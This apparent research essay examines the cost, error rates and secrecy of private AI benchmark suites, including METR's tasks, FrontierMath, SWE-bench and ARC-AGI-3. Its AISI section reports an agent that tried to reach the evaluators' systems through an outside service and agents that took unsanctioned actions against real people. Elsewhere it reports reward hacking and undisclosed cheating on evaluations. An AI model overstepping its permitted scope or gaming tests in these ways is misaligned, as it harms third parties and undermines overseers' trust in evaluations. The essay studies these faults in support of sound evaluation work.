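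Each doubling of the ceiling C adds only one doubling time to L, so a suite that could measure 32 hours instead of 16 would last four months longer, and one that could measure 160 hours would last about 13 months longer. The cost of the tasks rises much faster than L does.

### What a new task costs

Most of the cost is skilled people's time. Someone has to build the task, and others have to attempt it so that the custodian knows how long it takes. A rough model of the cost is

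cost per task = (H + N × T / S) × W

H is the hours needed to build the task, N is the number of successful human baselines the custodian wants, T is the task's length in hours, S is the share of people who succeed, and W is the hourly wage. Dividing by S accounts for failed attempts, which the custodian also pays for. The calculation treats a failed attempt as taking as long as a successful one, and it leaves out the cost of computing, reviews and discarded tasks.

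These figures are illustrative and do not come from METR. Suppose a task takes 80 hours to build, and the custodian wants three successful baselines of 16 hours each. If half the people succeed, it must pay for six attempts, or 96 hours. With building time, the total is 176 hours, which at $100 an hour comes to $17,600 per task, or $528,000 for 30 tasks. If only a quarter of the people succeeded, each task would cost $27,200.

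Published pay, at least for baselines, is lower than in this example. Lee reports that METR pays programmers a minimum of $50 an hour. At that rate, he calculates, a single attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more. He also doubts that METR could find enough experienced people, since many would have to leave their jobs for a month. Even if all the attempts ran at once, they would take a month, which is a quarter of the time it takes models' time horizons to double.

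METR has rarely managed to time long tasks. Version 1.0 had 14 tasks of eight hours or more, six of them with human baselines. Version 1.1 had 31, but only five had baselines, and METR used estimates for the other 26.

METR cannot pay programmers with its free computing credits, even though the credits a thief used up in March 2026 were worth more than the 30 tasks in the example. Money for programmers has to come from donors such as the Audacious Project, which The Indian Express lists as a METR funder.

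The table applies the same model to some ways of saving money, again with illustrative figures. It uses the same building time for both task lengths, which probably makes the longer task look better than it should.

| Arrangement | 16-hour task | 160-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| 80 building hours, three successful baselines | $17,600 | $104,000 |
| Building time cut to 20 hours | $11,600 | $98,000 |
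| One successful baseline instead of three | $11,200 | $40,000 |
| No baselines, estimated time only | $8,000 | $8,000 |

Thirty of the longer tasks with full baselines would cost about $3.1 million, nearly six times as much as thirty of the shorter ones, and would be usable for 13 months longer.

A new suite also makes old results harder to compare. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models for version 1.1. Some of the others were no longer available, and the oldest, such as GPT-2, would have needed large changes to the harness. METR had to combine these models' old scores with the new ones to draw the full trend.

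### Estimating times instead of measuring them

The largest saving comes from asking a researcher to estimate how long a task would take, as METR already does for most of its long tasks. When METR compared estimates with later baselines, which are timed attempts by people, 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. A single baseline was only slightly better, with 80% within a factor of three. By the same statistical model, the average of three successful attempts would be within a factor of about 1.8. A custodian that wants much more precision than an estimate gives therefore has to pay for several baselines.

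Errors in the recorded times matter most for the longest tasks. METR is more likely to have overestimated the length of these tasks, so a model that solves them looks more capable than it is. To gauge the effect, METR added random error to the task lengths, measured how the time horizons changed, and extrapolated backwards to estimate what error-free data might show. Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon was 25–40% lower on average. METR puts little weight on the exact figure because the same amount of added error sometimes left the result unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

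Another error works in the opposite direction. METR averages only the successful attempts, although a person who gave up would probably have needed longer. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that taking failures into account raised time horizons by 28–47%. A custodian might also save money by using its failed baselines as evidence, since it now pays for those attempts and discards them.

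The doubling time was much more stable in the same analysis, changing by less than 10% in every variation, including those that allowed for doubtful human times. Estimates may therefore be good enough for a custodian that mainly wants to know how fast models are improving, but they are much less suitable for deciding whether a particular model has passed a 16-hour threshold. ErnestScribbler could not test for one bias without more data from METR. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, their times would make those tasks look shorter than they are, and the doubling time could be wrong too.

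In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the baselines come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. METR describes its baseliners as skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Witkin is right that this group is narrow, though people without such skills could not attempt most of the tasks. Replacing the group with one researcher's estimate would save money but strengthen his objection.

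Precise human completion times may not be worth paying for on some tasks. Fithian (2026) used results from 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* to test how closely human time tracks difficulty for AI. Between 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that took people longer were hardly any harder for the models. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling of human time. A custodian could spend less on timing 2-to-30-minute tasks, but the tasks it needs now are the long ones, where human time still seems to track difficulty.

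Estimates do have one advantage for secrecy, since fewer people need to see the task.

### Tasks written by AI

Models can already write simple test items in bulk, as Claude did with the SWAA tasks, but METR has enough of those and needs harder ones. Its staff had no use for any of the evaluations that models designed in the TH2 tasks.

The models are getting better at designing evaluations. According to Newsroom America, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". That rating seems to contradict the claim that the designs are of no use to anyone. Newsroom America is summarising MIT Technology Review, so it may have lost a distinction, perhaps between a competent design and one that METR would adopt. Either way, METR's staff still have to write their own evaluations, though another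 year of similar progress could change that.

Even a model that wrote good tasks would save little on the longest ones. In the illustrative figures, cutting the building time from 80 hours to 20 lowers the cost of a 16-hour task by a third, but the cost of a 160-hour task by only 6%, because almost all of the money for the longer task goes on baselines. Someone would also have to check that the task was solvable and its scorer correct, which could take an expert days if the task was harder than anything the model could do itself. If the model was closed, its developer would also receive the task, as Anthropic presumably did with SWAA.

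### Scores without a ceiling

METR scores most of its tasks as pass or fail, so it learns nothing more about the best models from a task once they all pass it. A task with a continuous score, such as how much faster the agent made a program, can distinguish between models for longer. METR has tried this with a measure called the expenditure horizon, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. This horizon is the budget at which an AI agent and a human would have to spend the same amount to achieve the same improvement, and below it the agent is the better value.

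METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, they had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to less than two. Instead of paying people to repeat that work, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and separately had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind each improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at an assumed $150 an hour.

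Six models then tried to improve on a record from March 2026, with up to $10,000 per run for computing and other costs. Careful checking showed that the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random noise. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The estimated expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

So a single task was enough to separate the newer models from the older ones, and it left plenty of room for higher scores. Such a task saves money on baselines, but the runs are expensive. One full-budget run for each of the six models would cost $60,000, more than three of the 16-hour tasks in the earlier example, and a custodian would have to pay for new runs with every new model. METR may find this easier to afford than baselines if companies' free credits cover part of it.

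The method also gives up secrecy, because the contest's code and past records are public and a model may have trained on them. Starting from a recent record limits this advantage, since a model gets no credit for repeating old improvements, but it could still borrow ideas that volunteers had discussed and not yet used. A custodian could avoid this by writing a private optimisation problem, but would then have to pay people to work on it to measure how quickly humans improve on it. METR's interviews suggest that this would be expensive, since the contributors had spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

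Tasks that need human judgement cost more to reuse than tasks scored by a program, which costs almost nothing to run again, because people have to read each new model's evaluation designs. If two graders each spent half an hour on each of six attempts, grading one such task would cost $600 per model at $100 an hour. Grading 30 models would cost $18,000, slightly more than building and timing the 16-hour task in the example.

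## Finding errors in tasks that outsiders cannot inspect

Some private tasks contain errors from their first use. On 12 June 2026, Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics problems, after addressing errors in 42% of the original 350 problems. It corrected 135 and removed 12. Tier 4, the hardest part, shrank from 50 problems to 43, of which 12 are corrected versions.

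Few people outside Epoch could have noticed the errors. OpenAI owned most of the problems and had their solutions, so it could have looked for errors, but Epoch did the review that led to the new version.

### How Epoch found the errors

When Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024, it said that expert mathematicians had reviewed the problems and that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about one in 20. It also offered a bounty for reporting mistakes. A history of the benchmark on systems-analysis.ru describes an early second review of 35 problems that found two wrong answers and six missing assumptions. If this was the review behind Epoch's figure, the figure included only the wrong answers. Adding the missing assumptions would bring the total to as many as 8 problems in 35, or 23%. With such a small sample, the true rate could plausibly have been from 12% to 39%,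 so Epoch had some reason to expect more errors than it announced.

An outsider then found a mistake in one of the few published problems. The forum post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* points out that the first public example, on a conjecture about prime numbers, made no sense as stated. The mathematician who wrote the problem agreed that it contained a nonsensical formula, and Epoch's site now has a corrected version.

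On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced on the benchmark's web page, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, that its full review, done with the help of AI, had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed that most of the flags were right but wanted people to check them thoroughly before it published new scores. The final figure of 42% is higher, perhaps because the human reviewers found more errors or because they also fixed some that were not fatal.

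Epoch AI keeps the first version online, dated 28 February 2025 for Tiers 1 to 3 and 1 July 2025 for Tier 4. The errors went uncorrected for at least 15 months in the easier tiers and 11 in Tier 4. Epoch probably could not have done the same review much earlier, because a model that cannot solve a problem is unlikely to check the answer reliably. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, for example, GPT-5 Pro solved only six of the 48 private problems on Epoch's usual setup.

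This kind of review could compromise secrecy. If Epoch used a closed model, it had to send the problems, and presumably their reference solutions, to the model's developer.

### Higher scores, then saturation

All the scores rose on the corrected problems, but model rankings stayed broadly the same, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch's posts. Epoch recalculated scores on the new version for a selection of well-known models.

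Epoch corrected or removed 19 of the 50 Tier 4 problems, so about 30 of the 48 private ones had been sound. Before the correction, Google's system for mathematical research had solved 23 of the 48, or 48%. If it could not have passed any of the faulty problems, it had solved about three-quarters of the sound ones. That is an upper limit, because a model can sometimes work out what a badly worded question meant and give the expected answer.

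The errors also weaken one of the tests for whether OpenAI's models had an unfair advantage. GPT-5.4 Pro did much worse on the 28 Tier 4 problems that OpenAI had than on the 20 that OpenAI had not seen. Some of that gap could have arisen because the errors were spread unevenly between the two groups.

Epoch declared Tier 4 saturated in September 2026, about three months after the correction. QbitAI, a Chinese technology news outlet, reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% (40 of the 41 private problems) and had solved the last problem that no AI system had solved before. On the uncorrected version, an equally capable model might have levelled off at a little over 60%, and Epoch could have kept using Tier 4 in the belief that a third of it was still too hard for AI.

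### What faulty tasks do to a score

In the bookshop task, postage is free on orders of exactly £50. If the author of the scorer forgot this, the scorer would reject every correct repair. Across a whole suite, the effect of such mistakes is roughly

score = a × (1 − e)

A model's score is a × (1 − e), where a is the share of tasks it can solve and e is the share whose scorers reject correct answers. If e is 30%, a model that can solve 90% of the tasks scores 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%. The formula assumes that the faulty tasks are about as hard as the others and that no model passes a faulty task.

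The table applies it to 100 tasks, 30 of them faulty.

| Tasks the model is able to solve | Score | Points lost | Share of its failures that fall on faulty tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14% | 6 | 35% |
| 50% | 35% | 15 | 46% |
| 90% | 63% | 27 | 81% |
| 99% | 69% | 30 | 98% |

Faulty tasks lower strong models' scores the most, since a weak model would have failed most of those tasks anyway. They also hide progress. A model whose true score improves from 90% to 99% makes 90% fewer real mistakes, but its measured score rises by only six points. Because every score shrinks by the same proportion, the models stay in the same order, which fits what happened to FrontierMath's rankings.

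A faulty task can distort results more when a suite has only a few tasks at the top of its scale. A single task could have moved METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 by hours, so one faulty long task presumably could too.

Some scorers make the opposite mistake and accept wrong answers, which inflates the scores of weak models most. If scorers accepted any answer on a tenth of the tasks, a model that could solve no tasks would score 10%.

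### Audits of tasks that anyone can read

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, a public test of coding agents, shows that faulty tasks are concentrated among those that strong models fail. Each task has two groups of hidden tests. One group fails on the original code and should pass once the agent has fixed the bug, and the other checks that the agent has not broken anything else. Before release, engineers reviewed 1,699 candidate tasks, with three engineers to each task, and kept 500.

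For the audit, OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its o3 model did not reliably solve in 64 independent runs, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in at least 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%), or 16% of the whole benchmark. This figure is a minimum because OpenAI did not audit the tasks that o3 solved, some of which may have tests that accept wrong repairs.

In CAISI's tests, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87% on SWE-bench Verified and Claude Mythos Preview scored 90%. Both must have passed some faulty tasks, because a model that failed all of them could score at most about 84%. A test that rejects many correct repairs may still accept one that matches the original programmer's choices. A model could match those choices by following the project's usual style or by remembering the original repair from its training data. A high score on tasks known to be unfair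 is therefore a possible sign of contamination, and a custodian could keep a few such tasks to check for it.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement in February 2026, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, which would be about 220 of the 731 tasks in the public version. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, OpenAI blamed tests that programmers had written for one particular change to their own project and that are too strict for judging other people's solutions. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, which is again higher than the formula would allow if no model could pass a broken task.

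OpenAI has a commercial interest in this claim, because tests that reject correct solutions lower the scores of the models it sells. But others could check the claim because the tasks are public. In the forum discussion *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, one participant says they audited the whole set and found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable, some because the tests required exact class names that were missing from the instructions. The participant reported this to the maintainers and got no reply. Artificial Analysis had also dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its index of coding agents before OpenAI published its audit.

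FrontierMath has the highest figure in these audits, but this does not show that private tasks are worse than public ones, because the audits measured errors differently. Epoch counted every problem it corrected or removed, while OpenAI counted tasks with serious faults and, for SWE-bench Verified, looked only at those its model found hard. Mathematics problems and software repairs can also go wrong in different ways. The comparison does not give an error rate for UK AISI's question banks.

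Several qualified reviewers can approve a large number of faulty tasks, so a custodian's assurance that experts checked its suite is fairly weak evidence without an error rate. Publishing the tasks did not expose the faults quickly either. SWE-bench Verified had been public for 18 months when OpenAI reported its audit, slightly longer than FrontierMath's errors went uncorrected. The public tasks did give outsiders a second count of the faults, with a different result, while for FrontierMath they have only Epoch's count.

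### Faults in METR's and UK AISI's private tasks

When METR revised its suite of private tasks in January 2026, it removed or redefined 55 of the original tasks, about a third, and changed only the estimated human time on another 13. METR says most of the changes dealt with confusing descriptions, scoring errors, or tasks that agents could pass by reward hacking. These faults raise some scores and lower others, so their net effect on the old time horizons is hard to judge.

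A wrong time estimate can distort METR's results even if the scorer works perfectly. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* points out that METR's data gave 18 hours for the easy version of the contributor's task and 10 hours for the hard version. Nobody had succeeded in a timed attempt. METR's estimate relied mainly on the hours reported by a playtester the contributor had recruited, and both of them earned more if the number was higher. The contributor vouches for both reports but still distrusts the arrangement.

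An agent that solved the easy version and failed the hard one would be scored as solving an 18-hour task and failing a 10-hour one. When the contributor left out every task with an estimated time, the trend in time horizons barely changed. One likely reason is that the models of early 2025 failed most of the long tasks whatever their recorded length. The contributor warned that this might not hold for later agents, and by 2026 models were solving tasks of that length. METR could find reversed pairs like this one without outside help by comparing the recorded times of related tasks.

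In July 2026, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK institute AISI, described a fault with more serious consequences. Staff had accidentally made a cyber test impossible to solve, and the agent kept looking for another way to succeed. It wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, setting off a security alert. AISI found no damage or leak, but said the attempt could have worked against less secure systems.

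If the agent had given up, the institute might have recorded an ordinary failure. This is the more dangerous kind of error in a safety test, because it makes the model look less capable of an attack than it is.

A second configuration mistake affected runs between 25 and 28 July, in which agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible to solve within the agent's permitted scope. AISI thinks that tasks which seem nearly impossible push models towards such behaviour, but the faulty prompt is only part of the explanation, because some agents acted the same way with correct instructions. AISI is adding checks that its tasks are correctly specified and that an agent can solve them by the intended route.

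### Checks that keep the tasks private

A custodian can give a second specialist the question without the answer and see whether the two solutions agree. This catches wrong answers and missing assumptions better than asking the specialist to read the author's solution, since a reader can easily make the same mistake as the author. But it is slow. If each of FrontierMath's 338 problems took a specialist one day, checking them all would take about a year and a half of working days. The check may also miss an unstated assumption if both people make it because they have the same training.

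Models can do some of this work more cheaply, as Epoch's review showed. In *Every Benchmark is Broken*, Gabor tried this on a public agent benchmark whose tasks had each received about three hours of human review. He gave Claude Opus 4.5 the instructions, files, reference solution and tests for every task and asked it to rate from 1 to 5 how well the tests covered the work. Claude gave 15 tasks a 2 or a 3. Gabor read those tasks and judged that 13 had real problems and two were fine. A custodian could run the same review on private tasks, with the same risk to secrecy as in Epoch's review.

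A successful human baseline shows that a person can complete the task and that the scorer accepts at least one good solution, though the scorer may still reject others that are equally good. When everyone fails, as with the contributor's HCAST task, the custodian cannot tell from the result alone whether the task is very hard or broken. METR has few successful baselines for its longest tasks, and in May 2026 the UK institute still lacked them for most of its main cyber suite.

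Reviewing the tasks that no model solves, as OpenAI did with o3's failures, focuses people's time on tasks that are likely to be faulty. The method requires strong models. Before Epoch's GPT-5 Pro runs, AI systems had solved only eight of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, so reviewers would still have had to check the other 40. Once a model solves 90% of the sound tasks, most of the tasks left to review are faulty. But the method misses every task whose scorer accepts wrong answers, because models pass those.

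Transcripts can reveal some of these false passes. The UK institute reads them by hand for every capability result it publishes, and says that to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated those results. It also uses a language model to search for attempts to cheat. Ghanem recommends automatic graders that summarise where agents get stuck, which helps when there are hundreds or thousands of runs. If every agent stops at the same command, the custodian has good reason to check the machine as well as the models.

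AISI acknowledges that a transcript review can miss a lot. Models often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning. When asked afterwards, they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. The institute treats its automatic counts as minimum figures and expects cheating to become harder to detect as models improve. It adds that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

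A custodian can also rerun its scorer on the files that agents left behind. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) did this on 108 public tasks from a benchmark of professional work. The new scores contradicted the recorded ones in both directions, and the benchmark's own scorer gave some recorded passes a zero. The paper also checked whether the agent had really computed its answer, reported its success truthfully, and got similar results over five runs. Of 84 recorded passes, 19 survived all the checks. A pass could fail because the agent's results varied too much between runs, so the other 65 do not necessarily reflect faulty tasks.

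Sediqin and colleagues' method uses only material that a custodian of private tasks already has, so the tasks don't need to be published. It would not catch a wrong answer in the scorer, because the scorer would give the same wrong verdict again. METR made a related check when it moved its tests to Inspect, the UK institute's software. It ran five models on the old tasks under both systems, and only three tasks showed a statistically significant difference in success rates. This is good evidence about the software around the tasks but little evidence about the tasks themselves, which were the same in both systems.

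Epoch and METR both pin versions of their test suites, which means they give each version a fixed name and keep the old results. This lets readers see when a score changed because the test changed, but it does not find errors. Epoch reports how many problems it corrected and removed in each part of FrontierMath, but not the types of error, so readers cannot tell how many of the 135 corrected problems had wrong answers and how many needed only clearer wording. Epoch could publish those counts without revealing any of the problems.

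An outside auditor who promised secrecy could supply a second count of faulty tasks, which private suites lack. This check has the least documented use. The closest example is the independent review of the July incident that the UK institute intends to get from METR. They were still settling its scope when the institute announced it, and a review of one incident would not measure how many of the institute's tasks are faulty.

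An auditor could estimate the share of faulty tasks from a random sample, without seeing the whole suite. If 30% of METR's 228 tasks were faulty, a sample of 60 would give the rate to within about ten percentage points. But each auditor is another person who could leak the sampled tasks, and might miss the same faults as the original reviewers. Epoch AI would also need OpenAI's written permission before showing an auditor the FrontierMath problems that OpenAI commissioned.

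## Releasing part of a private suite: METR's example tasks and ARC Prize's tiers

A custodian that wants outsiders to check its work can publish some of its tasks and keep the rest private, as METR and the ARC Prize Foundation do. METR's public tasks are part of the suite it uses to measure models, and they count towards the results. ARC Prize made the public tasks in its newest test different from the private ones, and it leaves the public tasks out of official scores.

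### METR's public tasks

METR first released tasks in a collection of resources for testing whether models have dangerous autonomous abilities. It labeled the collection a version 0.1 beta and said it hoped to improve it in later numbered versions. The release included the source code for 31 example tasks and short summaries of about 186. METR later opened a public repository for HCAST, its largest set of tasks, where a password protects the solutions. Researchers can ask METR for access to the full suite.

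METR has made 34 of its 228 tasks public and asks people not to train models on them. The password keeps out web scrapers, but it doesn't stop someone who has it from training on the solutions.

| What METR provides | What an outsider can check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Task summaries | Which subjects and skills the suite covers | Whether the instructions are clear and the scorers correct |
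| Source code of example tasks | Whether the task works, by running an agent or feeding the scorer right and wrong answers | Whether METR built the private tasks as carefully |
| Results for every task | METR's calculations, and how far they depend on particular tasks | Whether a failure came from the model or from a faulty task |
| Full access on request | Everything above, for every task | Whether the outsider is right, since readers cannot see the evidence |

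METR chose which HCAST tasks to publish, and a custodian will naturally publish tasks that work well. Gary Marcus's good opinion of the published tasks is therefore weak evidence of the quality of the rest, and a random sample would provide better evidence.

METR's results have probably been more useful to outsiders than its example tasks. METR publishes its raw data and analysis code, and when it moved to version 1.1 of the suite, it put the data for both versions online. The HCAST contributor's analysis of leaked tasks used this kind of data.

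### ARC Prize's three sets

ARC-AGI-3, the newest ARC Prize test, consists of 135 small puzzle games, which the foundation calls environments. The model receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, chooses an action, such as pressing a key or clicking a cell, and then receives the result. It has to work out the rules and the goal itself.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the test, divides the games into three sets. Anyone can play the 25 public games. The foundation uses 55 semi-private games to test leading models through their developers' APIs, which sends the games to the developers' servers. It keeps the other 55 fully private for its prize competition and shares them with very few partners.

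ARC Prize requires zero data retention from every company whose model it tests, but admits that some semi-private material may leak over time. It keeps web search off during tests because a search could expose a puzzle online. Its sponsors, which include AI companies, get no special access to either private set. Three outside academics review its policy, including how it protects the puzzles, but they do not review each result.

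In an interactive game, the developer's server receives only the screens that the model reaches, not the program behind them. The model must finish one level before it sees the next, and ARC Prize stops a run when the model has used five times as many actions on a level as a typical person. A weak model may therefore expose only the first level of a game. The semi-private set leaks faster as models improve, because they see more levels, and all of them if they finish a game.

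Even a partial leak could raise a score considerably. ARC Prize scores each level by dividing the number of actions a good human player took by the number the model took, then squaring the result. If the person needed 10 actions and the model 20, the model gets (10/20)², or 25%. A model that already knew the rules could skip the exploring, finish in 10 actions and get 100% without having memorised a solution.

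To demonstrate the problem, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on all 25 of its public games by replaying people's moves. It also hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the games, then tested them on the whole public set, which the researchers had not seen. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another. The official leaderboard therefore never includes scores on the public games.

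Publishing sample tasks can make the private ones less useful as a test, even if no private task leaks. The earlier tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, used static puzzles, and *ARC-AGI-3* argues that their public and private puzzles were too similar. A developer could have a model invent millions of puzzles like the public ones, check the solutions automatically, and train a new model on the successful reasoning. The new model would be well prepared for private puzzles it had never seen.

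The foundation believes this happened, whether or not any developer intended it. As evidence, it cites a test in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched numbers to the colours that ARC puzzles use, although the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor ARC. This is good evidence that the model had trained on ARC material, but it is no evidence that private puzzles had leaked, because the colour scheme is public.

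For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation designed the private games with mechanics that barely overlap with those of the public ones. This protects the private games but makes the public ones a poor sample of them. Outsiders can learn the format from the public games and examine the human results on them, since ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* announces the release of 342 step-by-step records of people playing them. Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3* notes that the foundation publishes only overall scores for the 110 private games. Outsiders therefore couldn't drop a few suspect games and redo ARC Prize's analysis, as the HCAST contributor did with METR's tasks.

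### The public tasks as a leak test

A model that has trained on the public tasks should do better on them than on equally difficult private ones. The public part of a suite can therefore serve as a leak test, but METR's is too small to be sensitive. If a model solves a share p of the tasks in each group, the standard error of the gap between its two success rates is

SE = √(p(1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

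where n₁ is the number of public tasks and n₂ the number of private ones. With 34 public tasks, 194 private ones and a success rate near 50%, the standard error is 9.3 percentage points. The gap has to exceed 1.96 times that, or about 18 points, to be distinguishable from chance at the 95% level. A model could solve 65% of the public tasks and 50% of the private ones without failing the test.

The true threshold is higher, because METR's tasks come in about 80 families, and a model that solves one task in a family will often solve the others. In the extreme case, where a model solves either every task in a family or none, the suite would behave like about 12 public tasks and 68 private ones, and the threshold would be 31 points.

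More private tasks would hardly help. Ignoring task families, an unlimited number would lower the threshold only from 18 points to 17, because the 34 public tasks set the limit. Publishing half the suite would lower it to 13, but would make 80 more private tasks public. METR had few tasks to spare from the beginning. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* quotes a reply in which one of the 2025 paper's authors said that METR had made about as few tasks as it could while keeping the error bars acceptable. METR had already spent more than $150,000 on human baselines.

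In the check described earlier, METR found that most time horizons changed little without the public tasks, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%. METR also calculated the length of task that each model completes 80% of the time. Removing the public tasks generally changed these figures more, and lowered them somewhat for many recent models. Contamination could explain the drops, but the public tasks could also happen to be easy for their length.

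In the same check, METR lists only six public tasks that Opus 4.5 failed at least once, so a leak could have improved the results of its successor, Opus 4.6, only on those six. Opus 4.6 did better on five of them and failed the sixth on every attempt, although the solution was public.

Evaluators also can't tell from a gap between public and private scores whether the private tasks have leaked. If both groups had leaked, there might be no gap. ARC Prize tries to account for this by watching for a narrowing gap, which could mean that the semi-private puzzles have leaked too. But the gap also narrows when models become able to solve nearly everything in both sets.

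ARC Prize also uses the gap when it verifies systems submitted by outside teams. It accepts a new score only if the public and semi-private results are within 10 points of each other for ARC-AGI-1, 3 for ARC-AGI-2 and 15 for ARC-AGI-3. The 3-point limit looks too strict. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), ARC-AGI-2 has 120 semi-private puzzles. On a set that size, a system that can solve half of such puzzles could score 9 points too high or too low by chance. The limit would therefore exclude many legitimate systems unless ARC Prize has matched the two sets very closely.

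The foundation has contradicted itself about which ARC-AGI-3 set is harder. Its paper describes the public games as intentionally easier, but its current policy describes them as harder than the semi-private ones, with lower scores expected, and gives no reason for the change. This affects the leak test, because a system that scored ten points higher on the public games would look normal under the paper's description but suspicious under the policy's.

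### What triggers a release

Few custodians of agent tests promise to publish their private tasks on a set date, once models have saturated them, or after replacing them.

ARC Prize once promised to release private games after a set date. In 2025 it held a three-week preview contest for ARC-AGI-3 with three public games and two private ones, according to its *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition* (2025). On an archived version of the contest page, ARC Prize told entrants that they could run their agents on the private games once these became public, after the submission period. ARC Prize announced the results on 19 August 2025, but it is unclear whether the two games were public by then.

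The foundation promises to replace its main tests, but not to publish the old ones. It aims to bring out a new version about once a year, so that attention moves to new tasks as the old ones become exposed. It has kept to this schedule so far, launching ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. However, it still uses the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1 to verify scores, and its policy doesn't cover whether it will publish that set later.

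Saturation has not led to a general release either. FrontierMath's Tier 4 is saturated, but Epoch AI would need OpenAI's permission to publish the problems OpenAI commissioned. METR has reason to wait because it may want to run old tasks on future models to extend its chart. CAISI promised only a fuller account of PortBench, and had not published it when its evaluation reports stopped appearing.

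Some custodians rule out release altogether. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), a test for agents that operate graphical interfaces, publishes only aggregate scores from its private set. It ties each score to a fixed version of the data, prompts and scoring software, and excludes any model whose provider will not promise to discard the data. Readers have to trust that the version names refer to the files the custodian used.

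*Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes the most definite trigger for release. It describes PeerBench, a prototype platform that keeps a fixed number of secret tests in use. Each new test replaces one that reviewers have judged worthless or, if there are none, the oldest. The platform then publishes the retired test with the models' answers, the scores and the reviews, and never scores a new model on it. This suits short questions better than METR's longest tasks, which would be very expensive to replace at that rate.

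A custodian loses the least by publishing tasks it has already dropped, such as the 15 that METR removed from its suite and the 12 that Epoch removed from FrontierMath. Releasing them would not compromise future measurements and would show outsiders what kinds of faults had escaped review. The custodian would first have to check that no dropped task closely resembled one it still used.

### Sealing a task with a fingerprint

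Suppose the custodian of the bookshop task tests a model in June and publishes the task a year later. Readers would have only the custodian's word that the published files are the ones it used in June. The custodian might have noticed after the test that its scorer mishandled orders of exactly £50, and corrected the file without saying so.

To rule this out, the custodian can commit to the files in advance. It runs them through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing one character in the files produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two sets of files with the same one. The custodian publishes the fingerprint in June and the files a year later. Anyone can then recompute the fingerprint and check that it matches.

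The custodian should first add a salt, a long random number that it keeps secret until the release. Without a salt, someone could guess the contents and test each guess against the fingerprint. This would be easy for a FrontierMath answer that is a small whole number. For a long task, someone with a leaked copy could use the fingerprint to confirm that the copy was genuine.

The fingerprint also needs a date that the custodian cannot alter. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026), a project that makes sealed predictions about science, uses a service that anchors fingerprints in the Bitcoin blockchain. The project salts and seals some predictions individually, so it can open one without revealing the others. When it withdraws a prediction list, the old seal stays on record and a later entry records the withdrawal. A custodian that corrected a faulty task could likewise keep the old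 seal and add an entry about the correction, so readers would know which scores came from the faulty version.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) already suggested that a company could share the hash of a private benchmark and show its models improving on it over time, without ever publishing the benchmark.

To release tasks one at a time, a custodian can publish a separate salted fingerprint for each. It can also combine them in a hash tree, which *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes for arms inspections. With four tasks whose salted fingerprints are c₁ to c₄, the custodian publishes only the root,

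C = H(H(c₁, c₂), H(c₃, c₄))

where H is the hash function. To release the first task, it publishes the files, their salt, c₂ and the combined fingerprint of c₃ and c₄. A reader computes c₁ from the files, combines it with the other two values and checks that the result is C. The other three tasks stay secret. For METR's 228 tasks, each release would need at most eight such extra fingerprints. A plain list of 228 fingerprints would be only a few pages long, though, so a suite of that size hardly needs a tree.

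A matching fingerprint shows that the files have not changed since the custodian sealed them. It does not show that the tasks were good, and FrontierMath's faulty problems would have passed this check. It also does not show that nobody else had seen the tasks, because copying a file leaves its fingerprint unchanged.

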